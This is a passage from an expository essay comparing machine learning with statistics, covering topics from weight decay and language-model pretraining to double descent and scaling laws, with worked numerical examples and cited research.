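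The middle layers also change what fitting can achieve. Two neurons in the same layer can swap all their weights without changing the network's predictions, so no neuron has a "true" weight to estimate, unlike floor area, which had a coefficient in the house-price line. The loss can have many low points, and gradient descent may settle in one that is not the lowest. It is more exact to describe a deep classifier as a logistic regression that also learns its own input variables. Statisticians had fitted nonlinear models for decades, so Hastie and his co-authors' description still holds, but this does not show that statistical theory explains the behaviour of very large networks.

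### Penalties, priors and weight decay

Training often drives weights to extreme values, as happened with the single house. The common remedy is an L2 penalty, which adds λ Σ *w*² to the loss, where the analyst chooses λ. Adding this penalty to the squared loss of a linear model gives what statisticians call ridge regression.

Bayesian statisticians reach the same formula by another route. They describe their beliefs about the weights before seeing the data with a *prior* distribution, and multiply it by the likelihood to get the *posterior*, their beliefs afterwards. Suppose the prior for each weight is normal, with mean zero and variance τ². The negative logarithm of the posterior is then the negative log-likelihood plus

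(1/(2τ²)) Σ *w*²

and a constant. Minimising the penalised loss with λ = 1/(2τ²) therefore finds the peak of the posterior. A strong penalty corresponds to a confident belief that the weights are near zero. A full Bayesian analysis would keep the whole posterior distribution, including its width, whereas the penalty gives only the peak.

Instead of adding the penalty, engineers often use "weight decay", which shrinks every weight by a small percentage at each step. In plain gradient descent, the two give the same result. With λ = 0.05, the penalty adds 0.08 to the slope for *w* in the example, so the step ends at 0.863 instead of 0.871. Shrinking 0.8 by 1% and then taking the original step also ends at 0.863.

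The equivalence fails for Adam, a popular optimiser that divides each slope by a running estimate of its usual size. On the first step, that estimate equals the size of the slope, so the ratio is plus or minus one and the weight moves by the full step size of 0.1, from 1 to 0.9, with or without the penalty. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter designed a variant, AdamW, that applies the shrinkage separately, and its first step takes the weight to 0.892. Engineers who use AdamW are no longer doing ridge regression, and the normal prior only roughly describes what their program does.

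### Pretraining a language model

A large language model treats each possible next word as a class. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which may be parts of words.) Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Large Language Models* gives the text "So long and thanks for" and scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for the possible next words "all", "the", "your" and "that". The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

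By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₜ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

This holds for any sequence, even if the words are not independent. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. Minimising the loss maximises the product above, so pretraining is maximum likelihood estimation for a sequence of categorical variables.

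Suppose a model gives the three words of a short text the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The likelihood is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. Its negative logarithm is 4.605, an average loss of 1.535 per word. Engineers often report the exponential of this average, which is called perplexity in the publisher Manning's notes to a book chapter on pretraining. Here it is exp(1.535) = 4.64, so the model did as well on average as one choosing each word from 4.64 equally likely candidates.

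Training a language model uses ordinary statistical estimation, but the sample is unusual. Statisticians normally estimate something about a population, such as all the houses in a city. Developers of language models collect text from the web and filter it for quality and safety, so it is hard to say what population the data represent. This matters little to someone who wants a program that writes well, but it makes it unclear what conventional statements of uncertainty refer to.

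### Preferences and the Bradley–Terry model

The next stage, instruction tuning, uses the same loss on examples of instructions and good responses. After that, developers usually train a chatbot on people's preferences. Somebody sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score *r*, by assuming that

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

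Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, identifies this as the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It is also a two-class softmax, so it reduces to the sigmoid of *r*₁ − *r*₂. An answer with a reward of 1.5 beats one with a reward of 0.9 with probability 0.646, the same figure the neuron produced from *z* = 0.6. The developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, and the loss for each comparison is again the cross-entropy.

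Bradley and Terry's 1952 method gave each item its own score, so it could rank only items that somebody had compared. A reward model keeps their formula but adds a neural network that computes the score from the text. This makes it useful for chatbots, because it can score answers that nobody has seen before.

### Tibshirani's glossary

By the 1990s there were enough of these matches for Tibshirani to write a joking glossary of them, which *Statistics vs. Machine Learning, fight!* (O'Connor, 2008) reproduces. The table gives five of the glossary's pairs, followed by two from Eran Raviv's opinion piece *Machine learning is simply statistics*.

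| Machine learning | Statistics |
|---|---|
| weights | parameters |
| learning | fitting |
| generalization | test set performance |
| supervised learning | regression or classification |
| unsupervised learning | density estimation, clustering |
| softmax classifier | multinomial regression |
| feature engineering | variable transformation |

Tibshirani's last entries were about money. They listed a large grant as $1,000,000 in machine learning and $50,000 in statistics. They listed a nice place for a meeting as Snowbird, Utah, or the French Alps in machine learning, and Las Vegas in August in statistics.

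"Weights" and "parameters" mean the same numbers in the neuron above, but not every row matches exactly. O'Connor, who worked on language technology, was surprised to find "test set" in the statisticians' column, because he thought of measuring accuracy on held-out data as a machine learning habit. He said that statisticians judged a model's fit by assumptions about its errors. He also defended some of the new words, because "weights" helped him explain a linear model to people outside the field. A year later he added a note that he believed much less of his essay, and that statistics was "the real deal" but suffered from bad marketing.

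### Methods that start without a probability model

O'Connor's best counterexample was the *support vector machine*, which he said does not "require a lick of probability theory to understand". When many straight lines could separate two groups of points on a sheet of paper, the support vector machine picks the one with the widest empty strip on either side. Finding that line is a geometry problem, and it can be solved without assuming that the points came from a probability distribution.

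When the groups overlap, the method uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *yz*), with the labels *y* now written as +1 and −1. This is not a negative log-likelihood in the way that cross-entropy is. If it were, exp(−loss) would be the probability of each label, and its values for the two labels would always add up to 1. They add up to 0.74 at *z* = 0 and 1.14 at *z* = 1.

Statisticians can answer that some of their own classic methods also began without a probability model. In 1936, Ronald Fisher looked for the weighted sum of four measurements that best separated two species of iris, comparing the distance between the species' averages with the spread within each species. Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, notes that Fisher set up the problem without assuming any distribution. He used the normal distribution only later, to work out how often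 the rule would make mistakes. If discriminant analysis belongs to statistics, support vector machines can't be excluded just because they began without a probability model.

Friedrich and colleagues go further and credit support vector machines to statisticians. That description fits Vladimir Vapnik, who had a doctorate in statistics, better than his co-author Corinna Cortes, a computer scientist. Theorists still use probability when they ask how well the method will do on new points, because the standard guarantees assume that the old and new points come from the same distribution.

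Some work in online learning drops even that assumption. In online learning, a program makes a prediction, sees the result, adjusts and continues. Suppose it must follow one of ten weather forecasters each day for 1,000 days. It gives each forecaster a weight of 1, picks one at random in proportion to the weights, and after each day cuts the weights of those who were wrong by a fixed factor. For *N* forecasters and *T* days, a well-chosen factor keeps the program's expected number of mistakes within

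√(*T* log *N* / 2)

of the best forecaster's number. Here that is about 34 mistakes. The bound holds for every possible sequence of weather, even one that an opponent picked to make the program fail, so long as the opponent cannot foresee the random choices. All the chance in this calculation comes from the program, and none from the weather.

This is much further from ordinary statistics than a support vector machine is, since there is no population and nothing to estimate. But the statistician James Hannan proved a result of this kind in 1957, for players of repeated games. The update is also the same as Bayes' rule when the forecasters give probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, because multiplying a weight by exp(−loss) then means multiplying it by that probability. The guarantee holds even if the assumptions of Bayesian inference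 do not.

### Reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program chooses actions, receives rewards and adjusts its choices to earn more. Friedrich and colleagues distinguish it from other machine learning because it has "no predefined data". A program that learns chess by playing encounters only the positions that its own moves lead to, so its data change when its strategy does. The house-price line, by contrast, did not affect which houses came up for sale.

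The likelihood calculation reappears even here. Suppose the neuron from the start of the section chooses between two actions, taking action 1 with probability 0.646. One standard method computes the slope of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability and multiplies it by the reward. If the neuron takes action 1 and earns a reward of 1, the update is identical to the step worked out above, and *w* rises to 0.871. If the reward is −1, the step reverses direction, so *w* falls to 0.729, *b* falls to −1.035, and the probability of action 1 falls from 0.646 to 0.604.

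The arithmetic is that of logistic regression, but the outcome is now an action the program produced, not an observation of the world as in the first example, and the reward determines whether that action becomes more or less likely. Maximum likelihood gives the program no reason to try an action that looks poor in order to learn more about it, and no way to determine which of forty chess moves deserves the credit for a win.

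*No Intelligence Without Statistics* nonetheless places the subject within statistics, arguing that a program exploring its surroundings runs a sequence of hypothesis tests. This overstates the likeness. Someone testing two medicines wants to find out which is better while controlling the risk of error, but a program choosing between two nearly equal actions can get almost as much reward without ever finding out which is better.

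The statisticians have a stronger case on historical grounds. In 1933, William Thompson asked how doctors should divide patients between two treatments while still learning which one worked. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed tests that let inspectors stop sampling as soon as they had enough evidence, and he later built a general theory of statistical decisions. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* traces stochastic gradient descent to a step-by-step procedure that the statistician Herbert Robbins published with Sutton Monro in 1951. The next year, Robbins wrote about what people now call the *bandit problem*, in which a gambler must divide plays between slot machines with unknown payouts.

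Bandit problems can therefore be called statistics as reasonably as regression can. The case is weaker for problems in which an action changes what the program can do later. These are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. Friedrich and colleagues assign such processes to probability theory, but Richard Bellman and others developed the methods for solving them largely in operations research and control engineering. Reinforcement learning grew out of statistics and several other fields, and a program that learns chess in simulation uses little of what statisticians know about drawing conclusions from samples.

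Building chatbots involves both kinds of work. Developers fit the Bradley–Terry rewards by maximum likelihood, then commonly use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

### Search, architecture and hardware

Other parts of machine learning concern computation and would be difficult even if every probability were known. O'Connor's example was the machine translation of his time. Researchers used data to fit a probability model of how words in two languages corresponded, but finding the best translation under the model took too much computation, so they searched only a limited number of promising candidates. A chess program faces the same difficulty, although the rules of chess involve no chance.

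Engineers also choose an *architecture*, the arrangement of a network's layers and connections. Most large language models use the transformer, but Su lists several rivals that have given promising or competitive results, along with at least five optimisers that work for large models. Cross-entropy is the same for all of them, and engineers can use it to compare two designs after training. It does not specify what to build, and Su describes the search for a design as empirical trial and error.

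Hardware also imposes constraints. Jurafsky and Martin show that a logistic regression can be computed for many examples either one at a time or all at once, as a single matrix multiplication. Both give the same answers, so to a statistician they are the same method. The second is far faster on modern chips, and at the scale of a language model such differences determine whether training is possible. Su observes that engineers often change architectures to suit the hardware.

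This weakens the claim about methods less than it may appear to, because statisticians also write software and worry about speed. Anyone who counts computing as part of statistics, as Broman did, can include these subjects too. But the derivations above do not support including them, because they establish only a match between models and loss functions, and much of the work in machine learning concerns other things.

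### Whether language models need statisticians

Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that statisticians have something to offer the people who build language models. In his view, these models are already statistical in a broad sense that includes neural networks and other purely predictive methods, but they also need statistics in the narrow sense, which is concerned with interpretable parameters and uncertainty.

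Su's first reason is that language models depend heavily on data and produce random output, and statisticians specialise in both. His second is that the models are too large and complicated for anyone to derive their behaviour from first principles, so people must study them from the outside by relating inputs to outputs. He expects this to remain true because engineers change the designs faster than theorists can explain them.

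Some of his examples are already in use. A developer can mark text as machine-written by using a secret key to generate random-looking numbers that influence the choice of words. In human writing the words are independent of those numbers, so detecting the mark is a hypothesis test with independence as the null hypothesis.

Language models can also generate text faster by using what statisticians know as a form of rejection sampling. A small, fast model proposes a word, and a large model accepts it with a probability that depends on the probabilities the two models give that word. If the small model gave it 0.5 and the large one 0.3, the chance of acceptance is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. After a rejection, the program draws a replacement from a corrected distribution, so that any finished text is exactly as likely as it would be if the large model had generated it alone.

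These examples show that statistical methods are useful for running and examining language models, but they are weaker evidence that building one is a branch of statistics. Su compares language models to the systems that biologists and neuroscientists study, where researchers rely on statistical inference because they do not understand the mechanism. That reliance did not make neuroscience a branch of statistics. Su also expects a "mosaic" of separate statistical tools rather than a single foundation, and he warns that computer scientists, many of whom have substantial statistical training, may solve these problems first. His warning makes sense only if the same mathematics can be part of either profession's work.

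O'Connor had seen an example of this at Stanford in 2008, where the computer science department taught a course called machine learning and the statistics department taught a sequence called statistical learning. He found their contents "extremely similar" and would have bet that any of the lecturers could teach most of the other course. The courses differed most in how they were taught. The computer scientists had students do a large open-ended project, while the statisticians set problems and examinations.

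The argument about ownership can be reversed here too, since anyone who calls a neuron a logistic regression can also call a logistic regression a neural network with one neuron. Physicists could also claim ownership, because the softmax has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, which they have used since the nineteenth century to describe how likely a system is to be in each of its possible states. Engineers still use the word "temperature" for the setting that controls how random a chatbot's word choice is, but no one concludes from this that language models or logistic regression are part of thermodynamics.

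## Whether statistical theory explains very large models

People who call machine learning applied statistics often add "with a focus on large data volumes", as if size were the only difference. The formulas support this view, since cross-entropy loss is calculated the same way for one neuron as for a language model with billions of weights. But statisticians also have a theory about when a fitted model will do well on new data, and very large networks seemed to break its best-known rule.

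### Bias, variance and exact fits

Suppose many analysts each draw their own sample of house sales from the same city and fit the same kind of model. Their predictions for a particular house will differ. *Bias* is the gap between the average of these predictions and the true average price of such a house, and *variance* measures how widely the predictions scatter. With squared loss, the expected error on a new house equals the squared bias plus the variance, plus unpredictable noise.

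If prices follow a curve, a straight line has some bias however many sales the analysts collect. A polynomial with many terms can follow the curve, but it also fits the random variation in each sample, so its variance is high. Adding parameters usually lowers the bias and raises the variance, so error on new houses falls at first and then rises, in a U shape. The parabola that passed exactly through three house sales was on the rising side, since it priced the fourth house worse than the straight line did.

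Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman warned in their textbook that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly". In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) quoted the warning and pointed out that engineers routinely ignored it, training large networks until the training error was close to zero and still getting accurate predictions.

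*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains a formal version of the warning for philosophers. The *capacity* of a class of models is, roughly, how flexibly it can fit any set of labels. If the capacity is finite and there are enough data, the training error is probably close to the true error for every model in the class at once, so an analyst can trust a good fit. The guarantee weakens as capacity grows, and for modern networks it is so weak that it doesn't rule out any value of the true error.

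In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels and found that standard image-recognition networks still learned to fit every label. Networks of the same design classified new images well after training on the correct labels. Both sets of networks had the same capacity, so capacity could not explain why the correctly trained ones did well on new images.

### Double descent

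Belkin and colleagues studied how the U-shaped curve changes as the number of parameters keeps growing. In one experiment, they trained a simple network, whose first layer was random and fixed, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Training it amounted to linear regression on the random features from that layer. With 10,000 features, as many as there were images, the network could fit all the training images exactly. This point is called the *interpolation threshold*.

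Error on new images followed the familiar U-shaped curve up to the threshold, where it reached a sharp peak. Past the threshold, the error fell again and ended below the lowest point of the U. Belkin and colleagues named the whole curve *double descent*. They also found it in small neural networks trained in the usual way and in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

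Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the curve exactly for linear regression. (Hastie had co-written the textbook with the warning.) In their simplest case, each outcome is a weighted sum of *p* independent inputs, all on the same scale, plus noise with variance σ². The signal strength *r*² is the sum of the squared true weights. An analyst has *n* observations, and *g* = *p*/*n* is the number of parameters per observation. When *n* and *p* are large, the excess error, meaning the error beyond the unavoidable noise, is

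σ² × *g*/(1 − *g*) for *g* below 1

*r*² × (1 − 1/*g*) + σ²/(*g* − 1) for *g* above 1

With a noise variance of 1 and a signal strength of 5, the formulas give these values:

| Parameters per observation | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 5. The fitted model does worse than this near the threshold, but does better again beyond it.

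Below the threshold, *g*/(1 − *g*) equals *p*/(*n* − *p*), the number of parameters divided by the number of spare observations. With 100 observations, a model with 50 parameters has 50 to spare, so the ratio is 1. A model with 90 parameters has only ten left to average out the noise, so the ratio is 9.

Above the threshold, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and Hastie and colleagues study the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. For example, if a single observation has an outcome of 3 and one input equal to 1, the weight has to be 3. With nine inputs, all equal to 1, nine weights of one third fit just as well, and the sum of squared weights drops from 9 to 1. Extra inputs spread out the effect of noise in a similar way, so the variance falls. The bias rises because the observations carry no information about many combinations of the weights, and the smallest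 solution sets those combinations to zero.

Gradient descent on the squared loss automatically reaches the smallest solution if all the weights start at zero. This is one reason a network's training procedure can matter as much as its number of parameters.

The simple case reproduces the shape of double descent, but adding parameters does not make its predictions better overall. The lowest excess error above the threshold is about 3.47, compared with 0.11 at *g* = 0.1. Hastie and colleagues found other cases in which the lowest error lies above the threshold. In one, the regression leaves out some inputs that matter. In another, the inputs are many noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities, so each new input gives more information about them.

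*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, holds that double descent does not contradict the division of error into bias and variance. The assumption that variance always rises with the number of parameters is wrong, as the table's third column shows. Double descent is therefore poor evidence that deep learning lies outside statistics, since it also occurs in least-squares regression, one of the oldest statistical methods. But the regression takes its input features as given, whereas a deep network learns its own, and Hastie and colleagues warn that this could change the behaviour significantly.

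### Whether older theory was enough

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argued that even the second descent was partly an effect of how people drew the graph. In the random forest experiment, Belkin and colleagues first let a single tree grow more leaves, then added more trees once it could grow no further. Both steps increase the number of parameters, but averaging over many trees changes a model differently from growing one tree. Curth and colleagues plotted the two separately and found no second descent in either graph. They could also move or remove the peak by starting to add trees earlier.

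They found a similar switch in linear regression. Once the inputs outnumber the *n* observations, the smallest exact solution is equivalent to building *n* combinations of the inputs and fitting one weight to each. Adding more inputs improves the combinations, but the number of fitted weights stays at *n*.

To compare such models fairly, Curth and colleagues adapted a measure from the statistics of smoothing, the *effective number of parameters*, which depends on how strongly predictions respond to individual training outcomes. Suppose an analyst has data on 1,000 house sales and estimates a house's price by averaging the prices of the ten most similar houses sold. The method has no weights to fit, but its effective number of parameters is 1,000/10, or 100. When Curth and colleagues replotted the published experiments on trees, boosting and regression against this measure, the U-shape returned.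 They left deep networks for later work.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), by Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, extends the defence of older theory to deep networks. Wilson points out that double descent dates back to at least 1989, when the physicist Manfred Opper and colleagues described it. He also reproduces the random-label result without a neural network, using a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows for higher powers. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve but can still fit pure noise exactly. It generalises because the penalty favours simple curves, although it does not rule out complicated ones.

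Wilson holds that researchers already had a formula for this. Before seeing the data, an analyst gives each possible model a weight *P*, and the weights add up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(log(1/*P*) + log(1/δ)) / (2*n*)]

This bound does not include the number of parameters. An analyst can choose to give more weight to models that compress into small files, in which case log(1/*P*) is roughly 0.69 times the file size in bits. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, a million parameters stored at 32 bits each make the square root about 15, so the bound is useless, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the trained network compresses to 1,000 bits, the square root is only about 0.08. Wilson cites a real example in which Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this family to show, with at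 least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters would misclassify no more than 16.6% of new images in a standard set.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are not satisfied by explanations that appeal to simplicity. The classical theorems connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models. Newer explanations appeal to simple individual models, with small weights or short descriptions. In the view of Sterkenburg and colleagues, no theorem connects those properties to generalisation, so calling these models simple makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle.

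This criticism is strongest against accounts that only note that the fitted weights are small. It is weaker against Wilson's bound, which is a theorem and applies to individual models. But the bound can be used only after someone has trained a network and found that it compresses well. It does not explain why training on photographs or text produces compressible networks, and Wilson calls the stronger preference for simplicity in larger models a "fascinating open question".

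Even if Wilson's argument succeeded completely, it would not settle which field the theory belongs to. He credits the bounds to work by the computer scientists Leslie Valiant and David McAllester. He shows that deep learning did not need a new theory of generalisation, but not that the theory statisticians taught was enough.

### Barak's comparison with teaching

The best-known essay on the other side is *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* (2022), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. He argued that overparameterisation was not crucial to deep learning's success. Language models usually have fewer parameters than training examples, and he thought that what mattered was their absolute size. His argument therefore does not depend on double descent.

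The figures support him on the first point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind trained in 2022, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, or 20 tokens per parameter. Even GPT-3, which had unusually little text for its size, had between one and two. Belkin and colleagues had a similar reservation about images. A network may need about a billion parameters to fit a million images in a thousand categories exactly. Many networks had fewer, so they thought the classical U-shaped curve was a better guide to those networks.

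Barak accepts that the mathematics and code of deep learning are nearly identical to those of fitting a statistical model, but argues that the process behaves more like teaching mathematics to a student. Estimating a quantity from a sample brings diminishing returns, because halving the error typically takes four times as much data. Mixing data from different sources can also make the estimate worse. By contrast, a student who practises both algebra and calculus usually gets better at each and can apply the skill to new kinds of problems.

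Barak's evidence comes from networks trained without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of images. Engineers can then fit an ordinary linear classifier to the network's internal representations of images. Fitting the classifier is plain statistics, but most of the achievement is the representation, which is useful for many tasks that nobody specified during training. Barak and his colleagues also joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with labels, and lost little accuracy. The two networks had learned similar representations even though they had minimised very different losses.

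The comparison with a student describes how networks behave but doesn't explain why. Barak also acknowledged that some of his evidence was thin. His graphs of sudden gains in ability showed results for only three sizes of Google's PaLM language model. He aimed his argument at classical statistics "as it was studied in the past", since he knew that many statisticians had already moved beyond it. A statistician could accept nearly everything in the essay and still regard deep learning as part of a broader modern statistics.

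Barak and Wilson also disagree less than their titles suggest. Wilson says neural networks differ from other models largely in learning representations. His example is predicting the angle of a face in a photograph. Two photographs of faces at the same angle may differ in almost every pixel, so a method that compares pixels treats them as unlike. A network can learn a representation in which the two photographs are close together, and then estimate an angle far from any in its training data. Other methods can learn representations too, but Wilson thinks networks do so more efficiently for complicated data, and says it is not entirely clear why.

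The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that a complete theory of double descent in nonlinear deep networks "remains elusive". *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the statistical tradition as influential but expects the explanation to depend on particular properties of training and natural data. If so, a theorem that holds for every possible dataset would be too general to explain why networks do so well on real ones.

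### Scaling laws

Engineers planning a language model need to know how much better it will be if they make it larger or give it more text. A *scaling law* is a formula that answers this, and they obtain it by regression. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They then fitted an equation to the final losses. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text, the equation is

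loss = 1.6934 + 406.4/*N*^0.3392 + 410.7/*D*^0.2849

The constant 1.6934 estimates the loss of a perfect model, since even that model could not predict every word. The other two terms are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data. For Chinchilla, the equation gives 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142, or about 1.92. Doubling the training text would lower the loss by about 0.025, and halving the data term would take about eleven times as much text.

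A statistician would recognise every step. Each trained model is one observation, the predictors are *N* and *D*, and there are five parameters to estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues used a loss that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. It squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd training runs do not distort the fit. The calculation can get stuck at a poor answer, so the usual procedure repeats it from a grid of 4,500 starting points. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which describes the procedure, calls the choice of grid "entirely heuristic".

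The regression also had ordinary errors. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted the equation to 240 of the data points. It estimated the constant above *N* at 482 instead of 406, with a standard error of about 125, so that difference alone could easily be chance. Taken together, however, the published constants differed from the new ones by far more than chance would explain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes the error to problems with the optimiser and to rounding. With 1.4 trillion tokens, rounding the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data penalty by about 15%.

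The correction did not change the practical advice. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best balance between model size and data in three ways, and only the estimate based on this equation disagreed with the others. After the correction, all three agreed on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had proposed a scaling law that favoured much larger models trained on less text. Later researchers traced much of the disagreement between the two teams to which parameters Kaplan's team had counted and how it had set up the training runs. These were errors of measurement and experimental design, both of which statisticians study.

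Extrapolation is the riskiest part, since scaling laws are meant to predict the results of training runs larger than any in the data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the equation described Hoffmann's data well when fitted to all of it. When the researchers fitted it to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones, its errors grew with the gap in computing power.

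Scaling laws are therefore statistical in form. But engineers discovered them by training models and plotting the results, and no statistical theory had predicted the exponents. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a popular explanation is that models improve regularly because the data has regular patterns, such as a few words being very common and most being rare. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derived a scaling law for a toy model that predicts each word from the one before. They add that explanations from first principles "remain limited even in simple settings".

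Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went furthest towards a derivation. They considered what limits a model that has plenty of parameters but limited text:

1. Words that stand *n* places apart are correlated, and the correlation weakens as *n*^(−β).
2. In a text of *D* tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of a size proportional to 1/√*D*. A model can learn to use only the real correlations that stand out above them, so the distance over which it can use context grows as *D*^(1/(2β)).
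3. Longer context makes the next word easier to predict, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty shrinks as *n*^(−γ).
4. Combining these steps, the avoidable loss falls as *D*^(−γ/(2β)).

For a collection of children's stories, the researchers measured γ as 0.325. If β were 1, to take a round number for illustration, a hundred times more text would let the model use ten times more context, and the avoidable loss would fall by a little over half. The predicted exponents closely matched those of small language models they trained on the stories and on Wikipedia articles.

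Statisticians can take some credit for this derivation, because the 1/√*D* in its second step is the standard rule for how sampling error shrinks. But the derivation has limits. Counting long sequences of words directly would take far too much text, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained networks. They also assume that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, and expect this to fail for shallow networks and for older statistical methods that count short word sequences. The exponent therefore depends on the kind of network as well as on the language, and the tests did not include models as large as commercial ones.

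### What more data cannot settle

Some statistical results hold at any scale. Suppose a city sends a survey to all its residents, 60% reply, and half of those who reply support a new tram line. The share of supporters in the whole city is then

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × *q*

where *q* is the share among the people who did not reply. The replies contain no information about *q*, so support could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If a million people replied, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 0.1 percentage points, but it would apply only to those who reply. The range for the whole city would be as wide as before.

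*Statistics in the Age of AI* (Sosa and Betancourt, 2026) uses this kind of non-response to illustrate a general proposition. If two possible states of the world would produce data with exactly the same probabilities but differ in the quantity of interest, no method is guaranteed to approach the right answer in both, however much data or computing power is available.

To prove this, suppose the quantity is 30% in one state and 70% in the other. With enough data, a method that works in both states must almost always give an answer close to 30% in the first and close to 70% in the second. But the data have the same probabilities in both states, so any method's answers do too, and no method can work in both.

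The city can resolve this difficulty by visiting some of the people who did not reply, or by making an assumption about how they differ from the rest. Both add something that the original data lacked. An AI system could suggest either and carry out the follow-up survey. Sosa and Betancourt say that their result does not mark a boundary between human and machine intelligence, since a human statistician with only the original replies would have the same difficulty.

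The proposition is a good reason to doubt that size can replace study design, and it applies to machine learning as much as to a small survey. But it does not establish which questions a given dataset cannot answer. Researchers have to work that out case by case, and a large and varied body of text may contain outside evidence that a single survey lacks.

### From how a model is fitted to what it can do

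Developers pretrain language models by maximum likelihood. It does not follow that the models can only reproduce statistical patterns in their training text and cannot reason or do mathematics, though people sometimes draw that conclusion from the claim about methods.

There are a million ways to add two whole numbers between 0 and 999. Suppose a training text contains 10,000 of these sums, all correct. One setting of a network's weights might store the 10,000 answers in a table, and another might carry out column addition. Both would predict the answers in the training text perfectly, so their likelihoods would be equal, and maximum likelihood, as a rule for comparing settings, would give no reason to prefer either. The table would be useless for the other 990,000 sums, but column addition would get them all right. What a network can do depends on which setting training reaches, and people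 learn what it can do by testing it.

Barak compares training with biological evolution, in which many repetitions of a simple rule produced highly complex results. Nobody could work out whether an animal can navigate by the stars just from knowing that natural selection favours reproduction. Language models likewise have abilities that nobody directly trained them for. Wilson cites an experiment in which models trained only to complete text could forecast series of numbers about as well as models built for forecasting.

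Statisticians have their own reasons to avoid the argument. Sosa and Betancourt assume that AI can automate programming, model fitting and increasingly sophisticated methodological work. They call defending statistics by listing what machines cannot do "inherently unstable", because technical progress may enable machines to do anything on the list.

A system that proves a difficult theorem may still have learned most of its weights by maximum likelihood, so its success does not refute the claim that machine learning's methods are statistical. Even a perfect scaling law would predict only a model's average loss on text, so an engineer who knows in advance that the loss will be 1.92 still has to test whether the model can add.

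## Tests of statistical and machine learning models on the same data

Many researchers have run methods labelled "statistical" and "machine learning" on the same data to see which predict better. Any conclusion about the two fields depends on how the researchers sorted the methods into these groups, whether a tie is taken as proof that machine learning is statistics under a new name or a clear win as proof that it is something else.

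### Predicting patients' outcomes

Medical researchers traditionally use logistic regression to estimate risks, such as a patient's risk of dying within a month. They usually compare models by the *AUC* ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

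Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 predictors. The reviewers found 282 comparisons between a logistic regression and a machine learning model, and checked each for five possible sources of bias, such as giving the two models different predictors or testing a model on data that had already influenced its settings.

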